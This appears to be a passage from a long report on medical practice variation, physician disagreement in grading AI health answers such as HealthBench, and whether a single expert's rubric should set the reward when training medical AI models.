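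Levesque and Sutherland recommend answering the framework's questions through discussions with clinicians and patients. A systematic review they cite found 836 published studies of practice variation in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Measuring variation is now routine, but they think most atlases stop too early, before establishing whether the variation reflects patients' needs.

Their example is stroke care. The first Australian atlas, in 2015, reported that average hospital stays for older stroke patients ranged from 4.2 to 17.5 days. It did not adjust for how sick the patients were, and it had no data on deaths, complications or whether a hospital had its own rehabilitation service. A long stay could have meant poor care or on-site rehabilitation. Officials in New South Wales learned more from death and readmission rates adjusted for patients' age and illnesses. Clinicians helped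 interpret these figures, and the state expanded services such as remote specialist advice on strokes. Deaths within 30 days of the most common type of stroke have since fallen by 3.6%, and the variation has narrowed. Without a comparison state, it is hard to know how much of this is due to the programme.

### Which test works for which care

| | Effective care | Preference-sensitive care | Supply-sensitive care |
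|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' outcomes | Useful, though trials have usually settled the question already | Weak where survival is similar and the options differ in other ways | The best test, if chance decides who gets more care |
| Appropriateness review | Good, if it includes patients who went without treatment | Screens out unsuitable patients, but can't choose among acceptable options | Weak, because there are few agreed criteria |
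| Informed choice | Minor role, since nearly every eligible patient should have the care | The best test | Weak, because patients have little evidence to go on |
| Guidelines | The best test | Can list the options but not choose between them | Often silent or very broad |
| What stays undecided | Why a particular patient went without | The right rate wherever nobody has informed the patients | How much extra care is worth its cost |

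Even with good data, some differences can't be classified as justified or unjustified. Groenewoud and colleagues studied euthanasia in the Netherlands, where a doctor may end a patient's life only under strict conditions, including a request from the patient and unbearable suffering with no prospect of relief. Euthanasia's share of all deaths was 25 times higher in the municipalities with the highest rates than in those with the lowest. After they adjusted for age, church attendance, political orientation, income, self-rated health and the availability of volunteers, a sevenfold difference remained.

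None of the four tests can settle whether that difference is justified. Survival can't measure the success of euthanasia. The law sets the conditions, but no instrument measures whether suffering is unbearable, so reviewers can't compare need between towns. Part of the remaining difference may arise because some towns have better alternatives, such as excellent palliative care, or because their doctors refuse requests that doctors in the next town would grant. Doctors can refuse for reasons of conscience that no trial could show to be mistaken.

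## How clinicians disagree when they grade AI answers

Doctors who grade an AI model's answer to a written question all see the same text. Differences in illness, hospital beds and fees, which complicate comparisons of treatment rates, don't affect the grades, so any disagreement must come from the graders and how they read the text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, collected many such grades for HealthBench, a test of AI health advice published in May 2025.

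### What HealthBench's physicians did

HealthBench consists of realistic conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. The project involved 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to check Google's AI summaries of health information. It found a median of 12 criteria per question, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

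HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which are more general and apply to many conversations. OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether AI answers met these criteria, so that it could compare an AI grader's judgments with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, as did a physician and GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model used as the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the same gradings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 among the physicians. An AI grader can agree with physicians as much as they agree with each other and still side with the same group of them on every disputed answer.

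Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 marks from 186 of the physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

That figure makes the physicians' agreement look stronger than it is, because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Two graders marking at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For HealthBench, kappa is roughly 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354, or 0.36, which means the physicians disagreed only a little over a third less often than random graders would.

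### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the marks into three parts.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The physician: some graders are more lenient than others | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| The criterion: some are harder to meet | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the last part as pattern noise and occasion noise. But it must also include differences between the answers themselves, because some meet a criterion better than others and the physicians can agree about which ones do.

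The disagreement rate indicates roughly how large that component is. For yes-or-no marks, the variance between two graders of the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians makes up roughly 60% of it. Most of the rest is variation between answers or criteria that physicians see the same way. Differences in physicians' general leniency account for about 4% of the disagreement (0.0043 ÷ 0.11), and their differing reactions to particular cases account for most of the remainder.

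The factors the researchers could observe did little to predict which cases would divide the physicians. Differences among the 34 grading criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No two of the 26 medical specialties had disagreement rates that differed by more than chance could explain, although the rate was 25% in ophthalmology and 21% in family medicine. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty did not agree more than others, but this test is weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

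The physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. This is partly true by definition, since physicians don't disagree about an answer they all pass. The pattern held when the researchers left each case out of its own quality estimate, but quality then explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Missing information and open questions

One would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is uncertain. HealthBench makes it possible to test this because physicians, in a separate group process, tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases.

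| Type of conversation | Cases | Cases that divided the physicians | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares each row's odds of disagreement with those in the first row, where nothing was uncertain. The first-row odds were 0.15 (13.2 to 86.8), compared with 0.39 (28 to 72) when information was missing. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, although the margin of error allows for odds up to 25% higher.

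Graders can disagree because a question leaves out information. Suppose someone asks which painkiller to take for a headache and does not mention whether she is pregnant. One grader may picture a healthy adult and accept an answer that recommends ibuprofen, while another may picture a pregnant woman and fail it. The doctors who read short vignettes could also have imagined different patients.

The result for genuine uncertainty is more surprising, given how widely cardiologists differed on check-up intervals that the guideline left open. The reason may be that two cardiologists who would choose different intervals can both see whether an answer admits that the evidence is unsettled, which is what the criteria cover. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least about hedging, meaning how an answer expresses uncertainty (19.2%), and most about seeking context (30.0%).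 The finding therefore shows that physicians can agree on whether an answer handles an open question properly, but not that they would answer it the same way.

Better-written questions would remove some disagreement, but probably not much. The uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

### How a 2.4% share fits with steady practice styles

Differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in grades, which seems to conflict with the evidence that some doctors consistently treat more than others. Surgeons in the same city had very different rates of arthroscopy, and doctors who moved kept much of their treatment style. If doctors' standards are that stable, differences in their leniency as graders should account for more of the variance.

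Much of the conflict comes from how the number is expressed. The square root of 0.0043 is 0.066, so a physician's pass rate is typically about 6.6 percentage points above or below the average. If leniency follows a bell curve, the most lenient fifth of graders would have a pass rate about 18 points higher than the strictest fifth. That gap is about as large as the one in emergency doctors' opioid prescribing, and at the low end of those Song and colleagues found among specialists.

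The share also depends on whether one looks at single decisions or averages. The physician accounts for little of any one mark, but over many marks the case-by-case differences cancel out and the steady difference remains. If a physician grades *n* unrelated cases, the share of the differences between physicians' averages that reflects real leniency is:

0.0043 ÷ (0.0043 + 0.1763 ÷ *n*)

The reliability of a doctor's average mark is 2.4% for one case and 71% for 100 cases. Song and colleagues reported a similar reliability for doctors' treatment rates, which are also averages over many patients. A study of practice styles and a study of single marks can therefore report very different percentages for the same doctors.

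As with emergency admission rates, equal averages can hide disagreement. Two graders who each pass 77 of the same 100 cases could disagree on up to 46 of them.

Some of the disagreement that looks like criterion difficulty also reflects how individual physicians apply the criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for each physician's consistent way of applying each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half and the residual variance did not change. About 8% of the variance therefore seems to come from physicians who are consistently strict on one requirement and relaxed about another, much as a surgeon may operate readily on backs but not on knees. That is more than three times the share from general leniency.

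### What two graders can't show

In 94.1% of the cases, only two physicians graded the answer, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to show whose grade was unusual. The overall disagreement rate of 22.5% could mean that on every case about 13% of physicians would dissent (2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.225), and most of those dissents could be slips. It could also mean that the profession is evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the others.

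No physician graded the same case twice either, so the data can't show whether physicians would give the same grades again. Borgohain and Mariathas point to the pathologists who often changed their diagnosis of atypia when they reread a slide, and suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained part. This estimate is a guess, because grading a paragraph of advice is a different task from reading a biopsy. If it is right, most of the disagreement would still come from differences between physicians.

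### Marking a criterion and choosing it

The HealthBench marks have a more basic limit as evidence about standards, because a physician can mark a criterion as met without agreeing with it. In the invented rubric for the woman with breast cancer, the last criterion gave two points to an answer that recommended breast-sparing surgery. Surgeons who favour mastectomy and surgeons who oppose it would both mark that criterion as met whenever the answer made the recommendation, even though they would disagree about whether it belongs in the rubric.

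The physicians also marked only the 34 consensus criteria, the ones doctors are most likely to share. Other projects filter their criteria openly. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of AI medical consultations, three experts voted on each proposed criterion, and the developers kept those that at least two approved. A criterion that 90% of doctors support has a 97% chance of passing such a vote, and one that 20% support has a 10% chance. Measuring agreement only on the criteria that pass therefore leaves out much of what doctors dispute.

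Doctors readily approve criteria that others propose. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts judged whether rewarding each of 272 criteria would be medically correct and safe, and they agreed on 99.3%. *PRBench* (2025) reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether criteria for legal and financial questions were valid. These rates are high partly because almost any sensible criterion passes, so two doctors can write very different lists and still approve everything on each other's.

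Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, come closer to comparing what clinicians choose. They studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several drafts, and wrote a rubric for a good note. An AI grader scored 10 drafts with each rubric, and the researchers compared the rankings the two rubrics produced.

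Ten drafts form 45 pairs. For the first four versions of the software, two rubrics typically ranked 33 to 35 of these pairs in the same order, not counting ties, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. For the last three versions, the number fell to 31 or 32. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to better software, because by then most drafts scored near the maximum and their scores differed less. Inconsistent grading can't explain the disagreement, because the grader usually gave the same score when it applied a rubric twice.

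This probably understates how much two clinicians would differ about medical advice. Every rubric had to include two standard criteria, clinicians could start from a ready-made draft, and the researchers kept only rubrics that reliably scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. The task was also to record a consultation accurately, which involves less judgment than recommending an operation. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

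A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), reports that the clinicians largely agreed on what makes a high-quality note in general. They said it should be accurate and concise, summarise instead of transcribe, and put everything in the right section. They disagreed when they turned those qualities into criteria for one patient.

Physicians also leave out much of what other physicians require. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians in leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 questions, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers against rubrics of 30 criteria each. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria. Some of the gap is due to brevity, because a busy doctor may leave out a point they agree matters. The researchers had also excluded easy questions, on which AI models met more than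 half of the criteria. Still, the physicians who answered the questions would probably have written different criteria.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested whether improving an answer to satisfy one rubric also raises its score on another. They had AI models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. When they edited AI answers to meet every criterion in one rubric, the answers scored little or no better on the other rubric for the same question, but when they edited answers to fail one rubric, scores on the other fell substantially. The rubrics therefore overlapped much more on what makes an answer worse than on what makes it better. The experiment did not compare rubrics from two physicians, which may be more alike than a physician's and an AI model's.

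### When graders have to use clinical judgment

Agreement also depends on how much a criterion leaves to the grader's judgment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates factual disagreements about AI-written notes from disagreements of judgment. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made a mistake, but both may have good reasons when they disagree about whether a note is complete enough. The paper describes a review of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists worked from the same guidelines and transcripts, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, so the system's measured accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers used as the reference.

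In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, clinicians who rated AI advice on how urgently patients need care rarely differed much. Their ratings were 3 or more points apart on a six-point scale in 0.4% of cases in one set and 3.7% in another. This threshold is loose, since scores of 3 and 5 count as agreement. Wide gaps were most common for prudence, at 12.5% in the second set, and there were none for clarity or fluency.

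The clearest evidence of how doctors disagree when they must choose comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 25 US physicians 50 written cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.24. In the typical case, 18 physicians chose one option and 7 the other, so two physicians picked at random would disagree 42% of the time, nearly twice the rate among HealthBench's graders. However, the researchers designed the cases to force a conflict between values such as the patient's wishes and safety, so 42% is closer to the rate for hard dilemmas than for everyday medicine.

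The HealthBench results are therefore compatible with the evidence from practice. Physicians differ only modestly in overall leniency when they grade against criteria that doctors have already agreed on. They differ more when they write the criteria or have to recommend one option, which are the decisions a rubric's author makes.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In an earlier experiment, *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how such differences carry over into models trained on clinicians' ratings. Eleven consultants independently reviewed 60 hourly records of intensive care patients in Glasgow and rated how ill each patient was, from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record listed six items, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The researchers trained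 a separate classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on each consultant's ratings.

All 11 classifiers were run on 2,600 records from a hospital in Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The average kappa between two classifiers was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. The classifiers agreed less about patients who were about to be discharged than about those who were about to die, so they differed more where clinicians have to judge whether a patient can leave.

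Two of the consultants applied different thresholds, which carried over to the classifiers trained on their ratings. One consultant rated 3% of the Glasgow records C and 10% E, and the other rated 37% C and 2% E. Both applied their own rules consistently enough for the classifiers to learn them well. On the Swiss patients, the first consultant's classifier rated 1% C and 11% E, and the second's rated 13% C and 2% E. Both classifiers were trained on the same 60 patients, so the difference most likely comes from the consultants' ratings.

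Sylolypavan and colleagues also looked for a "super expert" whose ratings the others should defer to. They did not know which consultants were senior, so they checked whether the classifiers that best reproduced their own consultant's ratings also did best on the new patients. The correlation was 0.51, which they interpret as evidence that such an expert may not exist. This test is indirect, because a consultant can rate patients consistently without rating them well.

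The experiment used only sixty records, most of the classifiers predicted poorly, and the consultants rated severity while the test used discharge and death. These weaknesses, rather than differences between the consultants, may explain some of the disagreement between the classifiers. With five hours of readings and looser cut-offs, the average kappa rose to 0.59 for patients who died but reached only 0.28 for discharged patients.

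Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models by training a separate model on each clinician's rubrics, which would show how much one clinician's criteria change a model. They might change it less than 60 ratings change an untrained classifier, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text.

Language models behave somewhat like individual doctors. Chandak and colleagues ran each of their 50 cases 10 times on each of 12 models. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of 10 in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Most models' priorities were within the range of the 25 physicians', but four models gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

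In their explanations, the models usually mentioned considerations for both options before recommending one. A criterion that rewards discussing both options would therefore give full marks to two models even if they always recommended opposite treatments.

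## Should one expert's criteria be the reward target?

A developer can hire one clinician to write every rubric, or hire many and give each a different set of questions. Either way, one person decides which answer to a given question earns the most points. This costs less than convening panels, but there are better arguments for it.

### The case for a single author

The criteria in a rubric depend on each other. Suppose one surgeon awards points for asking what the patient wants before recommending anything, and another awards points for opening with a firm recommendation. An answer can't do both, so a committee that accepted both criteria would train the model on a contradiction.

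Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. One specialist revised each case as a whole, starting from an AI-written draft, and two other physicians checked the result. The researchers chose this over having several physicians write criteria separately and then pooling them or voting, partly because of the cost and partly because the criteria might be inconsistent. Both checkers approved 93.6% of the criteria. This suggests that one author can produce a rubric that colleagues find acceptable. It does not show that the checkers would have written the same rubric, because doctors approve most criteria that others propose.

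A known author can also explain why a criterion is there and declare any interest in it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) required the clinicians who wrote its criteria to declare conflicts of interest involving the AI models, related products and the organisations that write guidelines. Anyone with a direct conflict took no part in the final ruling on the affected criterion. A panel can follow the same rule, as this one did, but there may be nobody who can defend a criterion decided by vote.

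Patients normally get one doctor's judgment anyway. A man in Maine with an enlarged prostate got the advice of the surgeon he happened to see. If a careful surgeon writes the rubrics, a model trained on them should give the man advice about as good as that surgeon's, which may be better than he would otherwise get.

The last of the four arguments is that physicians grade so similarly that it might hardly matter which one a developer hires. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench's grades. This argument is the weakest of the four because physicians differ more when they choose the criteria themselves.

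### From one practice to every user

A doctor's habits affect only that doctor's patients. Hornsey's school health officer could decide how many children had their tonsils removed in one borough, but families who moved to another borough got a different officer. When a model is trained on one expert's criteria, that expert's preferences reach everyone who uses it. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model deployed unchecked "would amplify its particular values to patients at scale".

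Users also can't get a second opinion by asking a model the same question again. In 24 of Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians supported either option. But most of the models nearly always repeated their first recommendation, however divided the physicians were. The correlation between a model's inconsistency and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005.

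Training can also turn a mild preference into a fixed rule. Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training compares them with each other. As *ConRub-Med* describes it, the strength of the push towards or away from an answer depends on:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

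In the invented rubric for the woman with breast cancer, recommending breast-sparing surgery was worth 2 points out of 10. Suppose the model writes eight answers that all meet the other criteria. Four recommend the surgery and score 1.0, and four leave the choice open and score 0.8. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.107. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +0.94 to the answers that recommend the surgery and −0.94 to those that leave the choice open.

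If the author had made the recommendation worth only 0.2 points out of 10, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.98, and the standard deviation would be a tenth as large. The advantages would still be +0.94 and −0.94. Giving a personal preference a low weight therefore offers little protection once the model has learned to meet the other criteria, because the preference is then the only thing that makes the scores differ.

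Models do reach this stage on some questions. In *ConRub-Med*'s training run, the share of groups in which all eight answers received the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, and most of those ties were perfect scores.

Having a different expert write each rubric does not solve the problem. Suppose many training questions describe patients like Patient B in the vignette survey, and a different randomly chosen cardiologist writes each rubric. About 62% of the rubrics would reward recommending a defibrillator. The model can't see who wrote a rubric, so it earns the most on average by recommending a defibrillator every time. Patient B would then get that advice nearly 100% of the time from the model, compared with about 62% of the time from a random cardiologist. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes this general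 effect as preference collapse, in which training to a single reward makes majority views more dominant and answers less diverse.

### Are uniform errors easier to correct?

A defender of using one expert's criteria could reply that a uniform error is at least easier to find and correct. Chandak and colleagues collected 6,000 answers from 12 models by repeating their questions, while Cutler and colleagues relied on a survey mailed to 2,332 doctors to learn how they would handle three cases. A developer who finds a bad criterion can rewrite it and retrain the model, whereas persuading thousands of doctors to change a habit takes years.

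This argument is good when someone knows the right answer. If a rubric doesn't reward eye examinations for people with diabetes, any competent reviewer with a guideline can spot the omission.

The case for using one expert's criteria as the reward target is weaker where the only check is what other clinicians think. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make this point with 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66.2% of cases. Even if they were right in all of those, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on how often it was right in the other cases. The data can't narrow that range because nobody checked the answers against anything but opinion.

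Errors in preference-sensitive care are even harder to notice. A model that recommends mastectomy to every woman with early breast cancer gives each of them a medically acceptable answer. The fault appears only when someone compares women who want different things and finds that they got the same advice.

### One author or five

The vignette survey makes it possible to estimate how often an author's habit would end up in a rubric. The figures below are arithmetic. They assume that cardiologists write into a rubric what they say they would do, and that the developer draws authors independently from the whole country. If a share *p* of cardiologists holds a view, the chance that at least three of five hold it is:

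10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For the 21% who would see Patient A more often than the guideline advised, this comes to 0.058 + 0.008 + 0.0004, or about 7%.

| Criterion that might enter the rubric | One author | Majority of five | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: check-ups more often than every 4 months (against the guideline) | 21% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Patient B: discuss palliative care (advised by the guideline) | 29% | 15% | 4% |
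| Patient B: implant a defibrillator (against the guideline) | 62% | 72% | 83% |

A panel that decides by majority vote is less likely than a single author to write a minority's habit into the rubric. Five authors would reward over-frequent check-ups a third as often as one author would. But where most cardiologists depart from the guideline, a panel makes the departure more likely to enter the rubric. One author would leave out the discussion of palliative care 71% of the time, and a panel of five would do so 85% of the time. Both effects are stronger with a panel of 15.

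The first assumption is probably too pessimistic about written criteria. In HealthBench Professional, a test that uses clinicians' conversations with AI models, Kaul and Khurshid estimate that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of medical practice find that care follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and patients can miss recommended care for reasons unrelated to their doctor's opinion. Still, a cardiologist who would give Patient B a defibrillator might look up the guideline before writing a criterion about it.

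Kaul and Khurshid worry that clinicians who grade in the abstract defer to documents and leave out what they know from experience. This deference is mostly an advantage for effective care. Where the guideline doesn't cover a question or covers it only broadly, an author has no specific answer to look up, and the table's figures are more likely to hold.

### When the panel comes from one place

The second assumption fails if a developer recruits all five authors from one city. Cutler and colleagues found that cardiologists who would see Patient A too often were clustered in certain regions. The share of such cardiologists had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between regions. With an average of 5.6 cardiologists surveyed per region, chance alone would produce about 17 points (√(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 5.6)), which leaves roughly 14 points of real variation between regions (√(0.22² − 0.17²)).

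In a region one standard deviation above average, about 35% of cardiologists would therefore favour over-frequent visits. A panel of five authors from that region would write the habit into the rubric about 24% of the time, compared with 7% for a national panel. A panel of five from a region one standard deviation below average would almost never do so. Most of the disagreement between doctors is within regions, so a local panel is still better than one author.

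Moving criteria from one country to another causes different errors. In Hisada and colleagues' study, physicians adapting the HealthBench criteria for Japan had to replace foreign emergency numbers, American blood pressure categories and a blood thinner. An AI grader marked the same answers from 18 models with machine-translated criteria and with the physicians' versions. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, whereas simply repeating the grading changed 7.3%.

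The models' ranking changed little between the two versions, with a correlation of 0.817 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer who looked only at the ranking would probably have thought translation was enough. In training, however, each verdict is part of the reward, so a model could learn to give Japanese patients advice that suits another country.

### A different kind of criterion for each category of care

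One expert can write the rubric, but only some of that expert's beliefs should earn points. Wennberg's three categories of care help to identify which ones. The examples below are invented.

| Category and question | Bad criterion | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Effective care: someone with diabetes asks about eye examinations | The answer advises an eye examination if the patient's sight gets worse. | The answer says that people with diabetes need regular eye examinations even if they see well, and gives the interval in the current national guideline (named and dated beside the criterion). |
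| Preference-sensitive care: a man with an enlarged prostate asks whether to have surgery | The answer recommends surgery before the symptoms get worse. | The answer compares surgery with the alternatives and asks how much his symptoms and the risks bother him. If he has already said, its recommendation fits what he said. |
| Supply-sensitive care: a patient with stable angina asks when to return | The answer recommends a check-up every 3 months. | The answer gives the guideline's range, says that the evidence does not favour one interval within it, and lists symptoms that should bring the visit forward. |

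For effective care, the job of the expert writing the criteria is to find the evidence and state it accurately. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, seven specialists wrote the criteria and three other clinicians checked the evidence. Each criterion containing a medical claim needed at least one traceable source, and its weight depended on clinical importance and the harm an error could do. The specialists also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, for example distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". An expert may have good reason to disagree with a guideline, but should then have to cite the trial that supports the disagreement.

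In preference-sensitive care, a criterion that rewards mentioning the patient's wishes is not enough. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models one cancer case and one heart case. Each case included either no statement of the patient's values or one of 12, such as preferring quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5.

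All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. When a patient's statement should have made the advice more or less aggressive, one model moved in the right direction every time and another did so in only five of eight cases. When Basu instructed one model to list the patient's values before answering, its recommendations shifted slightly less than without the instruction. The study is a small pilot that relies on the models' own ratings, but it shows how a model could earn full marks for acknowledging a patient's wish while ignoring it.

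A developer could guard against this by writing two versions of the question. In one, the man with the enlarged prostate says that getting up five times a night is ruining his life and that he accepts the risks of surgery. In the other, he says his symptoms are a nuisance and he dreads side effects. The model would have to give suitable advice in both versions to earn full marks. A surgeon who favours early operations could write the criteria for both without changing his mind about surgery.

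For supply-sensitive care, no rubric author can justify a fixed rate. A cardiologist who recommends a visit every 3 months may be doing so because they have plenty of open appointments. In a rubric, that interval would become advice to patients in places where the nearest cardiologist has a long waiting list. Even the guideline's range of 4 to 12 months rests mostly on professional judgment, so a rubric should treat it as a reasonable range and not as a research finding.

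Somebody still has to decide which category a question belongs to, and a single author is most likely to go wrong here. A surgeon who holds the preventive theory of prostate surgery may regard an early operation as effective care that every suitable man should get. The best use of a panel may therefore be to find such questions. For *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers on women's health, four to six experts answered each question independently. If experts working this way split on a question that trials have settled, the developer should go with the trials. If trials have not settled it, the split is a reason to stop rewarding any one expert's choice. Some splits will come from missing information, which more than doubled the odds of disagreement among HealthBench's graders, and the developer can fix those by adding the missing facts to the question.

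### How the remedies compare

Researchers have proposed four main ways to make a reward depend less on one person's opinion. They have tested them to very different degrees.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel that keeps only shared criteria | One author's unusual habits | Errors that most authors share | Tested with AI models as authors (*ConRub-Med*) |
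| Criteria tied to evidence | Opinions that contradict trials | Questions with no good evidence, and unusual patients | Mainly used in tests of models so far |
| Credit for any acceptable option | The author's choice between options | Whatever the model already prefers | Apparently none in medicine |
| Keeping the spread of expert views in the reward | The loss of minority views | The choice of which view a patient gets | Tested with AI graders in place of experts |

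The closest test of a panel is *ConRub-Med*. Three AI models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for each of 5,166 questions, and a fourth kept the criteria that all three supported. The researchers then trained copies of one small model on either the shared criteria or a single AI model's criteria. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench questions, the copy trained on shared criteria scored 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for the copies trained on a single model's criteria. Two medical experts who did not know where the criteria came from rated 99.3% of the shared ones as clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single model.

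The advantage was much smaller across all six medical tests, with an average of 49.3 against 47.5 to 48.9 for the other models. The model trained on shared criteria became much worse at following instructions, scoring 45.3 on one test where the others scored 80.6 to 82.8. Each comparison used a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also warn that the three models that must agree on the criteria may share an error, and that requiring all three to agree can remove useful criteria.

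The vignette survey shows how serious that second problem could be with cardiologists. Under the same assumptions as before, three cardiologists would all favour a defibrillator for Patient B only 24% of the time (0.62³), so requiring unanimity would remove most of that error. But all three would include the discussion of palliative care only 2% of the time (0.29³), so the same rule would also remove good advice that most doctors neglect.

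Using AI models instead of clinicians to write rubrics does not remove the dependence on a single expert. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model writes the rubric from the question and one reference answer, which its instructions describe as ideal. If the question has two good answers, the rubric is based on the one that the reference answer's author chose.

Tying criteria to evidence deals with errors that a panel would keep, such as the defibrillator error. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines. This makes the criteria more consistent, but guidelines go out of date and are written for typical patients.

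Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who did not always take her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, had made her legs swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling had worsened her low potassium. A guideline-based AI service advised more furosemide and two additional drugs. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and cut the number of pills, and she improved. Her physician's plan could have lost points under a rubric drawn only from guidelines.

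Giving equal credit to all acceptable options keeps the expert who writes the criteria from choosing between them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that training loses legitimate differences of view when it reduces several acceptable answers to one target. But equal credit doesn't make a model neutral. If every sampled answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model keeps whatever leaning it had. In Basu's study, with no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, and those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Equal credit would leave these different defaults in place. It needs to be combined with a criterion that makes the recommendation depend on what the patient wants.

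Developers should also be careful about how they break ties. *ConRub-Med* uses another AI model to pick the better of two answers when every answer in a group has the same reward. This can catch an error the rubric missed, such as a wrong calculation, but on a question with two acceptable options it could reintroduce one grader's preference.

The fourth remedy keeps the disagreement in the reward. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several reward functions whose preferences divide in the same proportions as people's. If 62% of people prefer one answer, about 62% of the reward functions should too. Developers can then train a separate model on each. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reviews related methods that represent a reward as an average and a measure of its spread.

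For preference-sensitive care, this keeps options that a vote would discard. But it could reproduce the problem Wennberg found in Vermont, because a patient's advice would depend on which model answered. It would also preserve support for Patient B's defibrillator in proportion to the number of cardiologists who are wrong about it. The spread of views may be more useful as a warning that a question is open than as something for the model to imitate.

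Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a simpler way to use disagreement, with AI models as the graders. They first trained a small model five times on the same medical rubrics, changing only the grader. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the choice of grader affected the result substantially.

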